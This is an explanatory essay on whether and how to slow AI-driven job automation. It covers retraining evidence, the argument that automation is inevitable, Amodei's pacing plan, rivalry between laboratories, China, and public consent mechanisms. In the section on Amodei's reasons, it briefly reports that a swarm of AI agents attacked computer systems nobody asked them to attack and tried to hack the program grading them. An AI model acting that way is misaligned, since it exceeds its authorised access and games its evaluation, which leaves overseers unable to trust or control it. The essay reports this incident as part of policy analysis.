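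Telephone operators show how differently automation can affect existing workers and newcomers. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in over half of the US telephone network, one city at a time. Feigenbaum and Gross found, in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), that young women who entered the labour market afterwards were as likely to have jobs as before, because offices and restaurants took on more of them. But women who were operators when their city switched were more likely, a decade later, to be in lower-paid work or out of work. AI has so far hurt newcomers more than experienced staff. If firms start to dismiss experienced workers, each lost job will probably do more harm.

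There is little evidence on what people displaced by AI go on to earn. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call-centre workers who leave their jobs take other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Many of those jobs are also exposed to AI, the problem Fan describes.

### Does retraining work?

Retraining sometimes works, but its record is too uneven to count on for millions of people. In a large randomised trial of American government training for adults and displaced workers, access to training funds had not raised earnings after 30 months (Fortson and colleagues, 2017). Programmes that train people for particular industries do better. Katz, Roth and colleagues reviewed several randomised trials of these programmes in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found that they raised pay by more than a tenth, and the best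 by about a third. But these programmes carefully select their applicants, who are mostly low-paid workers trying to move up. They may do less for a 50-year-old claims adjuster trying to get back to her old salary.

Evidence on Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers displaced by trade, is mixed. An official evaluation in 2012 found that after four years participants were earning less than similar workers, partly because they had spent longer out of work while training. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Hyman compared workers whose applications went to more and less lenient officials. Those who got into the programme earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but by the end of that period they were no longer earning more each year.

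Speed could make retraining harder. McKinsey expects the vast majority of the 11 million workers in its estimate to need substantial retraining. Colleges and employers would have to train about 1.1 million people a year if this took ten years, but about 3.7 million a year if it took three. Trainees would also need to know which skills employers will still want when they finish, and a two-year course is riskier if AI could do the new job by then.

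### Why firms may be slow anyway

Opponents of a deliberate slowdown can argue that firms will take years to replace workers whatever governments do. Farboodi and colleagues model one reason, which is that AI needs data about the particular task it will do. In their model, workers doing a task produce data that make AI better at it, and a firm automates the task once AI is cheaper than a worker. Automation can happen quickly in industries that produce a lot of useful data, but tasks with little data remain with people for much longer.

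Under certain conditions the model leads to full automation, but slowly. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power law in time. For example, people might do half of all tasks after ten years, a quarter after twenty, an eighth after forty and a sixteenth after eighty, so the share halves each time the number of years doubles.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds because it assumes that the stock of machines and computing power stays fixed, while technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. When Farboodi and colleagues let capital grow in their model, output explodes and wages stagnate. The data shortage might also be temporary if simulated workplaces like Mechanize's can stand in for real ones. Even if people keep some tasks for eighty years, a driver or translator could lose their job in the first five.

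In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* (2026), the economist Ben Jones gives another reason to expect slow change. Most work involves many steps, and the slowest step limits how much the whole can speed up. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced nearly as much because other parts of research still take time. People who can do the remaining steps become more valuable. Jones accepts that the move to new work "can be quite painful".

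Many firms are also far from being able to replace much of their staff with AI. SIEPR reports that the US Census Bureau estimates about 20% of firms use AI, most of them only occasionally or in one or two parts of the business. Only 5% of firms say it has affected employment, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses. Firms have to reorganise work, connect AI to their data and train staff, which can lower productivity at first. Firms bought personal computers in large numbers in the 1980s, but the economic benefits did not appear until the late 1990s.

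AI is spreading faster than the personal computer did, and at least 700 million people used leading systems every week by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). These figures mostly measure use of AI as a tool. An employee can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but her employer may have to rebuild a department to replace her. Agents that can do more of a job without help would reduce that rebuilding, so the slow adoption of earlier models is only a rough guide to how quickly agents could replace workers.

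If adoption stays slow, a speed limit would rarely restrict anyone, so it would protect few workers but also sacrifice little output, apart from the cost of running it. A limit would have large effects only if firms would otherwise move fast, which is when Fan's simulation suggests workers would need it most. Slow adoption is therefore a stronger argument against acting urgently than against having a limit ready.

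### What would change the case for slowing down

Layoffs of experienced staff would strengthen the case most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that one early study found suggestive signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs in California. If employment in an occupation began to fall by much more than about 3% a year, employers could no longer make the cuts through departures alone at the rate Lehr and Restrepo estimated. The case would weaken if young people moved into other occupations at similar pay, or if better studies traced most of the hiring gap to interest rates or a general surplus of graduates.

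Researchers could also compare people who lose their jobs to AI in fast-changing occupations with people who lose similar jobs in slow-changing ones. If the two groups' losses were equal, slowing deployment would still let more people retire before their jobs disappeared, but would do little for those who lost their jobs later. If losses were much larger in the fast-changing occupations, even a few years' delay could help the people affected considerably.

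Better retraining could strengthen or weaken the case for a slowdown, depending on how long the slowdown would last. If a course reliably led to a well-paid job after two years, that would be a good reason to give workers two years' warning, but a poor reason to slow automation for twenty years.

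## Whether a slowdown could hold

A country that decided to slow automation would still have to maintain the slowdown despite competition. A laboratory that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country may likewise lose business to its neighbours. The founders of Mechanize go further and argue that nobody can prevent full automation.

### The argument that full automation is inevitable

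In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett and colleagues argue that physical constraints and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop and in what order. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water eventually reaches the valley floor.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. Part of their evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same idea at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around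 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been isolated from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they had irrigated fields, cities on a grid, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

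They argue that the efficient way to do most work is to leave people out. A vacuum cleaner helps a cleaner, who still has to be in the room, while a thousand factory-built robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They expect full automation to have the same advantage in virtually every job, and any country that refuses it to fall far behind.

Simultaneous invention shows that one inventor cannot stop a technology by refusing to work on it. If Bell had given up, people would have had Gray's telephone. Similarly, an engineer who resigns from Mechanize probably won't prevent full automation. But a government is in a different position, because its laws apply to both Bell and Gray.

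The evidence from isolated societies is patchier. Mexican potters put wheels on small clay animals long before Cortés arrived, but nobody there built carts, probably because there were no oxen or horses to pull them. The Incas ran an empire of perhaps ten million people using knotted cords instead of writing. The lack of carts in Mexico fits the claim that people adopt what works. But it also shows that a society can know about a technology for centuries and hardly use it if it isn't worthwhile, and taxes and permits affect whether a technology is worthwhile.

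### How earlier restrictions fared

Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have restrained some technologies. They think restraint works when a substitute is about as good and nearly as cheap, and fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

Barnett and colleagues give nuclear power as an example of a technology with good substitutes. Americans could burn coal and gas instead, and after the 1970s utilities ordered almost no new reactors for decades, because of cost as well as public opposition. Labour-replacing AI also has a substitute, which is the person who does the job now. By Barnett and colleagues' own rule, a restriction should be fairly easy to keep up where AI is only slightly cheaper than that person. This is also the automation that economists such as Acemoglu most want to slow. Where AI costs a hundredth of the wage, the pressure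 to evade a restriction would be much greater.

Human cloning has been possible in principle since Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. Dozens of countries have banned it, and although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. Barnett and colleagues reasonably reply that it is too early to tell, because a cloned child would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Cloning shows that rival countries can keep to the same taboo, but few of them had much to gain by breaking it.

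Nuclear weapons are a harder test, since the advantage they give is immediate. Barnett and colleagues cite them as a failure of control, because many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts. However, President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and more than sixty years later only nine do. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Treaties and inspections helped, as did American promises to defend allies that had no bomb. It also helped that weapons-grade uranium and plutonium are very hard to make.

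Advanced AI, like nuclear weapons, depends on a scarce input, since only a few factories can make the best chips. But countries with nuclear weapons don't sell them to businesses abroad. If only two or three countries developed labour-replacing AI, their companies could still offer it to employers everywhere. Non-proliferation is therefore an encouraging precedent for limiting who builds such systems, but a much weaker one for limiting who uses them.

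The two clearest failures were attempts to keep a technology inside a country's borders. Britain banned the export of cotton machinery in 1774 and did not fully lift its controls on machine exports until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, left for the United States in 1789 and had spinning machines, built from memory, running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. That was nearly twenty years after Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill in England. It is hard to say how much of the delay the ban caused, because America was also short of mechanics and capital.

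Barnett and colleagues say American efforts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. That is true of the Clipper chip, a device that would have let the government decode calls. Officials proposed it in 1993 and had given it up by about 1996. Federal prosecutors also investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for three years, then dropped the case without charging him. But the government did not lift most of its limits on exporting strong encryption until 2000. Until then, American companies sold many foreign customers a weaker version, so the policy delayed the use of strong encryption for most of a decade without stopping it.

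Neither Britain nor the United States was trying to protect jobs at home. British mill owners could use as many spinning machines as they liked. These cases help in judging whether chip controls will keep AI from China, but they show little about whether a city could limit its own robotaxis.

### Delay is compatible with inevitability

Barnett and colleagues write that delaying or regulating the use of such a technology "may be possible". They deny only that people can forgo it entirely.

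That does not affect the economic arguments for a slowdown. Lehr and Restrepo's automation tax phases out as workers move to other jobs, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit can rise every year. Neither policy requires anyone to believe that people will still drive taxis in 2100. Barnett and colleagues themselves treat timing as a choice, since they describe their company's decision as whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it. If a startup can hasten full automation, a government can presumably delay it. Barnett and colleagues oppose a delay because they think full automation is desirable, which is a separate argument from whether a delay is possible.

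If full automation is inevitable, that is a bigger problem for people who demand public consent. The public could postpone automation but never refuse it, so it would have something closer to a right to set the terms than a right to consent. That right could still be worth a lot to a 50-year-old driver who needs another fifteen years of work.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei used to hold a view much like that of Mechanize's founders. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped. By September he had decided that companies had to slow down anyway.

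Amodei gives two reasons for pacing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, doing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

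The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to this step at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance can be verified.

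Training would continue throughout the slowdown. Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. He believes an extra year or two of work with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

Jobs play a small part in this. He lists serious economic disruption among the risks of AI, but neither of his two reasons for slowing down concerns employment. He writes that society must have a say in how AI is used, and that pacing would leave more time for public deliberation. But the three steps give decisions to companies, evaluators and governments, and none of them lets the public refuse. A parliament could act during the extra time, but if it didn't, the companies would carry on once the evaluators were satisfied.

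A slowdown of a year or two could also help safety researchers much more than displaced workers. It could give researchers time to find out why agents misbehave. But at the 2.7% a year that Lehr and Restrepo estimate, only about 5% of workers in disrupted jobs would leave them in two years.

Anthropic's first delays were far shorter than that. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and the steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and the wait could grow over time. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company also moved more than 100 staff to safety work and delayed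 its next model by six weeks, to January. Amodei called that delay "very substantial". If every laboratory had delayed by six weeks, agents on any given day would have managed tasks about 23% shorter than otherwise, based on METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months.

### How rivals and governments responded

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both backed Amodei on the day his essay appeared. But an endorsement does not guarantee that a company will slow down. Musk also signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and he launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

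President Trump was less receptive, saying that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Republicans in Congress followed his lead and did little about AI, but that Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and may push a bill through. China called the campaign for pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The accusation is partly fair, since Amodei presents pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead.

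Amodei wrote on X on 6 December that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that both should join a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes him as calling the chances of such a pause "very low", especially of a long one, but adding that "we should try".

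Amodei also seems to have said something new about jobs. *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇, reports him as saying that AI deployment may need to slow down because of the risk to employment. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) reports him as saying that employment risks could affect when AI systems enter the American economy. The first is a recommendation, but the second could be just a prediction. Both articles paraphrase him briefly without quoting him, and the Reuters account of the post, published by AsiaOne as *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), does not mention employment.

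If the first version is right, Amodei has moved closer to the economists who want slower automation. His earlier proposals on job loss would not have restricted the release of models. Neither report describes a rule that would slow deployment or names anyone who would decide how much unemployment is too much.

### Rivalry between firms

Even if every laboratory wanted all of them to slow down, each would still be tempted to cheat. Suppose a pact to go slowly is worth 2 units a month to each of two laboratories, because it makes an accident less likely. A laboratory that secretly speeds up gets an extra 10 units a month until the other finds out and the pact collapses. Over two years, a laboratory that cheats for *d* months gains 10*d* and loses 2 × (24 − *d*). It comes out ahead if it can cheat undetected for more than four months.

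The numbers are invented, but they show why Amodei starts with evaluators. If outsiders with employee-like access would notice a secret training run within weeks, cheating would stop being worthwhile. Even a pact between honest firms could break if the reward for being first grew. If being first to a new ability became worth 100 a month, a laboratory would lose by cheating only if it were caught within about two weeks.

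Shareholders add to the pressure. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the six-week delay. International Business Times reports that OpenAI has told its employees to embrace Wall Street's pressure before its own listing, planned for 2027. Investors who bought shares expecting fast growth will not put up with many delays that only their company observes.

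American law also makes a joint delay difficult. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers claim the executives' public support for slowing down amounts to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

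The subscribers have to show that there was an agreement, and four executives who each say in public that AI should slow down have not necessarily made one. An actual agreement would be harder to defend. A society of engineers once argued that its ban on price competition among members was needed to prevent unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. Courts would probably reject the same defence from laboratories that agreed to release models more slowly, or from employers that agreed with one another to keep their staff.

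Antitrust law does not prevent a company from slowing down by itself, as Anthropic has done, or Congress from passing a law that slows all of them. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies that want a common pace therefore need the government to set it or at least approve it. That is an advantage for anyone who thinks the public should decide, because voters can remove a government but have no such power over a group of companies.

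### China and downloadable models

If American companies kept to a slower pace, Chinese ones could overtake them. In the post quoted by International Business Times, Amodei expects democracies to slow China with export controls on chips, better security at laboratories and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If China falls further behind, democracies can slow down without being overtaken. He also expects China to slow itself down a little, because its rulers will see AI as a political threat, as they did their technology industry. In 2020 and 2021 the Chinese government stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group and fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion.

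The cotton machinery example shows a weakness in this plan, which calls for China to cooperate on restraint while the United States tries to hold it back. Chinese officials have noticed this conflict. Export controls gain time, but they also give China a reason to build its own chips and to distrust an offer to slow down together.

At present, American laboratories could pause only briefly before losing their lead. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If American laboratories paused for a year and their rivals continued at the same speed, the rivals would overtake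 them.

The rivals might not keep up their pace, since they partly depend on American technology. A US rule that took effect in November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A laboratory that learns from stronger models by distillation would also progress more slowly if those models stopped improving. The three-month gap measures how closely the rivals follow the leaders, and it is less certain how fast they would advance if they took the lead.

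Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released. An employer who downloads one in 2026 can still use it to replace clerks in 2030, whatever Anthropic and OpenAI agree in the meantime. This is a significant problem for a plan to slow displacement by slowing the laboratories, but much less of one for a rule about use. A city that requires a permit for driverless taxis can refuse one whether the software came from California, Beijing or a free download.

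### What companies and countries have signed

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not just machines that outperform everyone, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The accord's commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

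Auditors could help with pacing, because someone has to check that companies keep to a limit on speed. But a company can do all of these things and still release a model as fast as it likes and sell it to employers who want to replace their staff. A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks embarrassment, the president's displeasure and perhaps stricter laws later.

The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. After a summit in September, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said both countries should keep AI "always under human control", writes Catherine Thorbecke in *The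 AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

An incident channel is worth having. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed their first treaties limiting the number of nuclear missiles. But neither government in these talks has promised to develop AI more slowly, and neither has mentioned jobs there. To limit training runs, the two governments would have to let inspectors into each other's data centres, and they are a long way from agreeing to that.

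### Slowing use at home

A country can decide how many of its taxis may be driverless without China's agreement. It can let its laboratories work at full speed, keep any military advantage they provide, and limit only how employers use the results.

Local restrictions of this kind can last for decades. New Jersey banned drivers from filling their own petrol tanks in 1949, and attendants were still doing it for them more than 75 years later. Oregon kept a similar ban from 1951 until 2023. The bans lasted even though drivers in nearly every other state used self-service pumps, because people won't travel far to buy petrol and inspectors can easily see who is filling the tank.

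Both conditions hold for taxis, shops, care homes and building sites, but they mostly fail for office work. A firm that gives half of its bookkeeping to an AI agent looks the same from the street, so a government would need access to its records to find out. Others would detect a driverless taxi quickly but might miss an automated accounts department for a long time, and this difference in detection time has the same effect here as in a pact between laboratories.

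Office work also crosses borders more easily. Suppose a call centre has costs of 100, of which 60 are wages for calls that AI could handle for 20. A foreign rival that uses AI has costs of 60. If the first country forbids its call centres to automate, they have to charge two thirds more than the rival, and they will lose most of their foreign customers and many of those at home. AI would then do much of the work abroad, and the rule would not have saved those jobs. For taxis, the same rule would only raise fares, because taxi rides cannot be imported.

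In *The New Geography of Jobs* (2012), the economist Enrico Moretti estimated that about two thirds of American jobs are in local services, which people buy near where they live. Restrictions on deployment would be easiest to keep in these jobs because they face little foreign competition, but robots still have trouble replacing people in many of them. The AI agents of 2026 are best at work done on a computer, much of which belongs to the other third, where foreign competition would make restrictions harder to keep.

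A government could regulate the companies that buy a service instead of those that sell it. If American banks had to let customers speak to a person, they could not avoid the rule by hiring an automated call centre abroad. The rule would also protect the workers in Manila who answer many of those calls, which a limit on American call centres would not do. But this approach would not help exporters, whose customers live under other governments' rules.

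Europe's treatment of genetically modified crops shows what a region can lose under such a policy. The European Union has approved hardly any of these crops for growing since the late 1990s, and its farmers grow only an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Yet they feed their animals tens of millions of tonnes of imported soya, most of it genetically modified. In 2006 the World Trade Organization ruled, after complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina, that Europe had unduly delayed its approvals. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina. So a large and rich economy largely kept a profitable technology out of its fields for a quarter of a century without becoming poor, but it kept importing the products and lost some of its research.

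AI laboratories might follow their customers. They fund new data centres by selling AI to employers, and they learn from how employers use it. A small country that restricted deployment would hardly affect them. The United States is their most important market, so an American limit on replacing workers would probably slow research too. Supporters of pacing might welcome that, but people worried about China would not.

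How far a slower country would fall behind depends mostly on how fast the others grow. If AI raised growth abroad from 2% to 3% a year and a cautious country got only half of the increase, its economy would be about 5% smaller than theirs after ten years. Many voters might accept that for an easier transition. If growth abroad reached 20% and the cautious country managed 10%, its economy would be 58% smaller, and few governments would stay in power with a gap that large. Barnett and colleagues' warning about falling behind is right if AI speeds up growth that much, but much exaggerated if it adds only a percentage point. A country that began cautiously could watch its neighbours to see which case it was in and then buy systems that others had already tested, but it would not recover the income it gave up while waiting.

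## How a public could give or refuse consent

A government that could enforce a slowdown would still need to find out whether its people wanted one. It could wait for an election, hold a referendum, or ask a group chosen by lot. Some AI companies consult the public themselves, and some employers have to bargain with their workers before they automate. These procedures differ in who takes part and in whether anyone has to act on the result.

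| Procedure | Who takes part | What they decide | Does the result bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election and legislation | Adult citizens, through representatives | Who governs, on all issues at once | Yes, until a later legislature changes the law |
| Referendum | Citizens who turn out to vote | One written question | Often, though some are advisory |
| Citizens' assembly or deliberative poll | Usually a few dozen to several hundred people chosen by lot | Recommendations, or answers to a survey | Rarely |
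| Company consultation | People invited by the company or its partners | Mostly how a product should behave | No |
| Workplace bargaining | An employer and its workers' representatives | Pay, staffing and the terms for new technology | Yes, for the workers it covers |

### Elections and ordinary laws

Elections are a weak way to give or refuse consent to AI because voters choose one representative for taxes, rent, schools and AI together. Suppose 70% of voters want slower automation, but only 3% would switch candidates over it. A candidate ahead by 55% to 45% can ignore them and still win, but one ahead by 52% to 48% would lose if that 3% moved to the opponent, so even a low-priority issue can matter in a close race.

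Local grievances can also make an issue a higher political priority. Opposition to data centres transformed the 2026 midterm campaign and led President Trump to defend the industry, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026).

State legislatures considered 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 145, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws that unions had asked for. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that these laws limit how employers can use AI to fire, overrule or watch workers. Such laws address the use of AI to manage workers more than its use to replace them.

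California's legislature addressed job replacement more directly in 2023, when it voted to require a trained person in every heavy driverless truck. The bill passed the state Senate 36 to 2, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, and he vetoed a similar bill the following year. Truck companies could call the bill regulatory capture, since the Teamsters union campaigned for it to protect its members' jobs, and the union could call the vetoed bill's defeat capture too. But voters can replace both the legislators and the governor.

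### Referendums

A referendum lets voters decide one issue separately from all others. The United States has no national referendums, but many of its states and towns hold their own. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters sided with limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November 2026. They approved five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, among other measures, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped or endorsed data centres. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory.

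These towns are a poor guide to the whole country, because people are more likely to demand a vote where opposition is already strong. The measures also concerned data centres and the land, water and power they use. A town that bans them can still lose call-centre jobs to AI running in another state.

According to Bonatesta, Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters to approve any development that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power or use over half a million gallons of water daily. This rule avoids asking voters about every small project. A similar rule for automation might require a vote before machines took over a certain share of an occupation.

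Voters can also refuse a technology after it is built. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up the completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it has never run. This is about as clear a refusal of deployment as any public has given, though the result would have been reversed if fewer than one voter in a hundred had switched sides.

The companies with the most at stake can spend heavily to try to win a public vote. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent around $200 million on a California ballot measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors. It passed with about 59% of the vote, and the legislature needs a seven-eighths majority to amend it. Noema reports that California had already passed a law to make initiative funding more transparent, so disclosure alone did not solve the problem. A spending cap would do more, but American courts treat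 such caps as limits on free speech.

Money does not always decide these votes. Massachusetts voters gave more than 80,000 Uber and Lyft drivers the right to unionise and bargain collectively in 2024, according to SSTI's *2026 state legislatures*. The vote gave drivers a procedure for negotiating how the companies should treat them, but did not settle the terms. Voters also seem to value referendums themselves. Sabino (2026) reports in *Voters Are Siding with Direct Democracy in Seven States* that in November 2026 Missouri and Montana wrote a right to direct democracy into their constitutions, while voters elsewhere rejected attempts to restrict ballot initiatives.

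### A Belgian panel on AI

Few voters have time to study AI before a referendum. In a citizens' assembly, a small group does so on everyone's behalf. Organisers choose the members by lot to mirror the population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, while it chaired the Council of the European Union. The foreign ministry recruited 60 people by lot from across the country, and they met over three weekends, according to Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. They began in February and approved their final text on 21 April, according to the panel's report (Missions Publiques, 2024).

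The first of the panel's nine messages, on work, was that AI "must assist humans, not replace them", according to the summary in *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024). The panel members had spent three months on the subject, and they directly answered the question of whether to deploy labour-replacing systems.

The panel had no visible effect on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Parliament had passed the Act in March, and national governments gave it their final approval on 21 May, before the panel presented its results on 25 May. The Act sets rules for AI that employers use to recruit or manage staff, but it does not stop them from replacing staff. In describing the results, Press Club noted that the citizens' concerns differed somewhat from the Act, particularly on the environment and deepfakes.

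The organisers never meant the panel to bind anyone. Democracy Technologies reports a growing backlash from critics who think assemblies take power from elected representatives. It quotes Maarten Demarsin, one of the Belgian organisers, as replying that the aim "is not to replace the role of legislators". His reply answers the critics, but it also means the panel could not give or withhold consent.

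A panel can have more influence if politicians agree beforehand to be guided by it. The county board in Sonoma County, California, did this with an assembly on the future of its fairgrounds, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Ireland went further by letting voters decide after an assembly had discussed the question carefully. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and in a referendum the following year 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban from the constitution.

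Sixty people are a small sample. If a country were evenly divided, a simple lottery would give one side or the other at least 36 of the 60 seats about one time in six. Organisers can reduce this risk by balancing the group for age, sex and education, but people who dislike politics may still refuse the invitation.

Organisers can also control what a panel discusses. The Belgian Foreign Ministry chose the topic and ran the panel itself. A ministry that wanted a favourable answer could ask the panel how to make the best of automation without asking whether to allow it.

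### Do people change their minds?

An assembly's report shows what its members could agree on, while a deliberative poll measures how many participants changed their minds. Researchers question a random sample, then give its members balanced briefing materials, time to talk in small groups and a chance to question experts who disagree. They then ask the same questions again and compare the answers with those of a control group that did not deliberate. In a poll on California's future, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used two control groups, only one of which watched the briefing video, to help separate the effect of information from the effect of discussion.

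In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that help make decisions about people's jobs, health care and housing. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. An estimate based on 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so it is only a rough guide to what informed Coloradans would think.

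Colorado revised its plans through an official working group. According to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*, the group, whose members included the head of the state's Chamber of Commerce, unanimously backed changes to the law in March 2026 after critics had blamed it for driving business away. Organised interests were represented in the group, while the people in the poll had only been asked for their opinions.

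Deliberation changes opinions. The Carnegie Endowment reports that after Stanford brought Californians and Texans together to discuss energy, Democrats viewed nuclear power more favourably and Republicans were more open to a carbon tax. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that groups moved towards the positions their members had supported in discussion, and that this link was stronger when speakers gave good reasons, but not when their arguments were new. This suggests that people respond to more than the newest talking point, which is mildly reassuring about manipulation. But organisers could still favour one side by choosing experts who give good reasons mostly for that side.

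### Open consultations and company forums

California has tried to reach more people by letting anyone take part. Engaged California's questionnaire, *Impact of AI on work* (2026), was open from 7 May to 2 July. According to Government Technology, the state asked people how AI had affected their jobs, what they expected it to do to the economy and what the government should do about it. It then invited some of them to small online discussions, choosing by lottery from those who had expressed interest, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that more than 2,700 people took part. That is about one adult in 11,000, and the lottery excluded anyone who had not expressed interest.

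The three most popular themes were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where AI can be used safely, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). None is specifically about jobs, although the questionnaire was about work. The state published this report on the public's views on 13 October, about two weeks after Newsom signed the laws that unions wanted.

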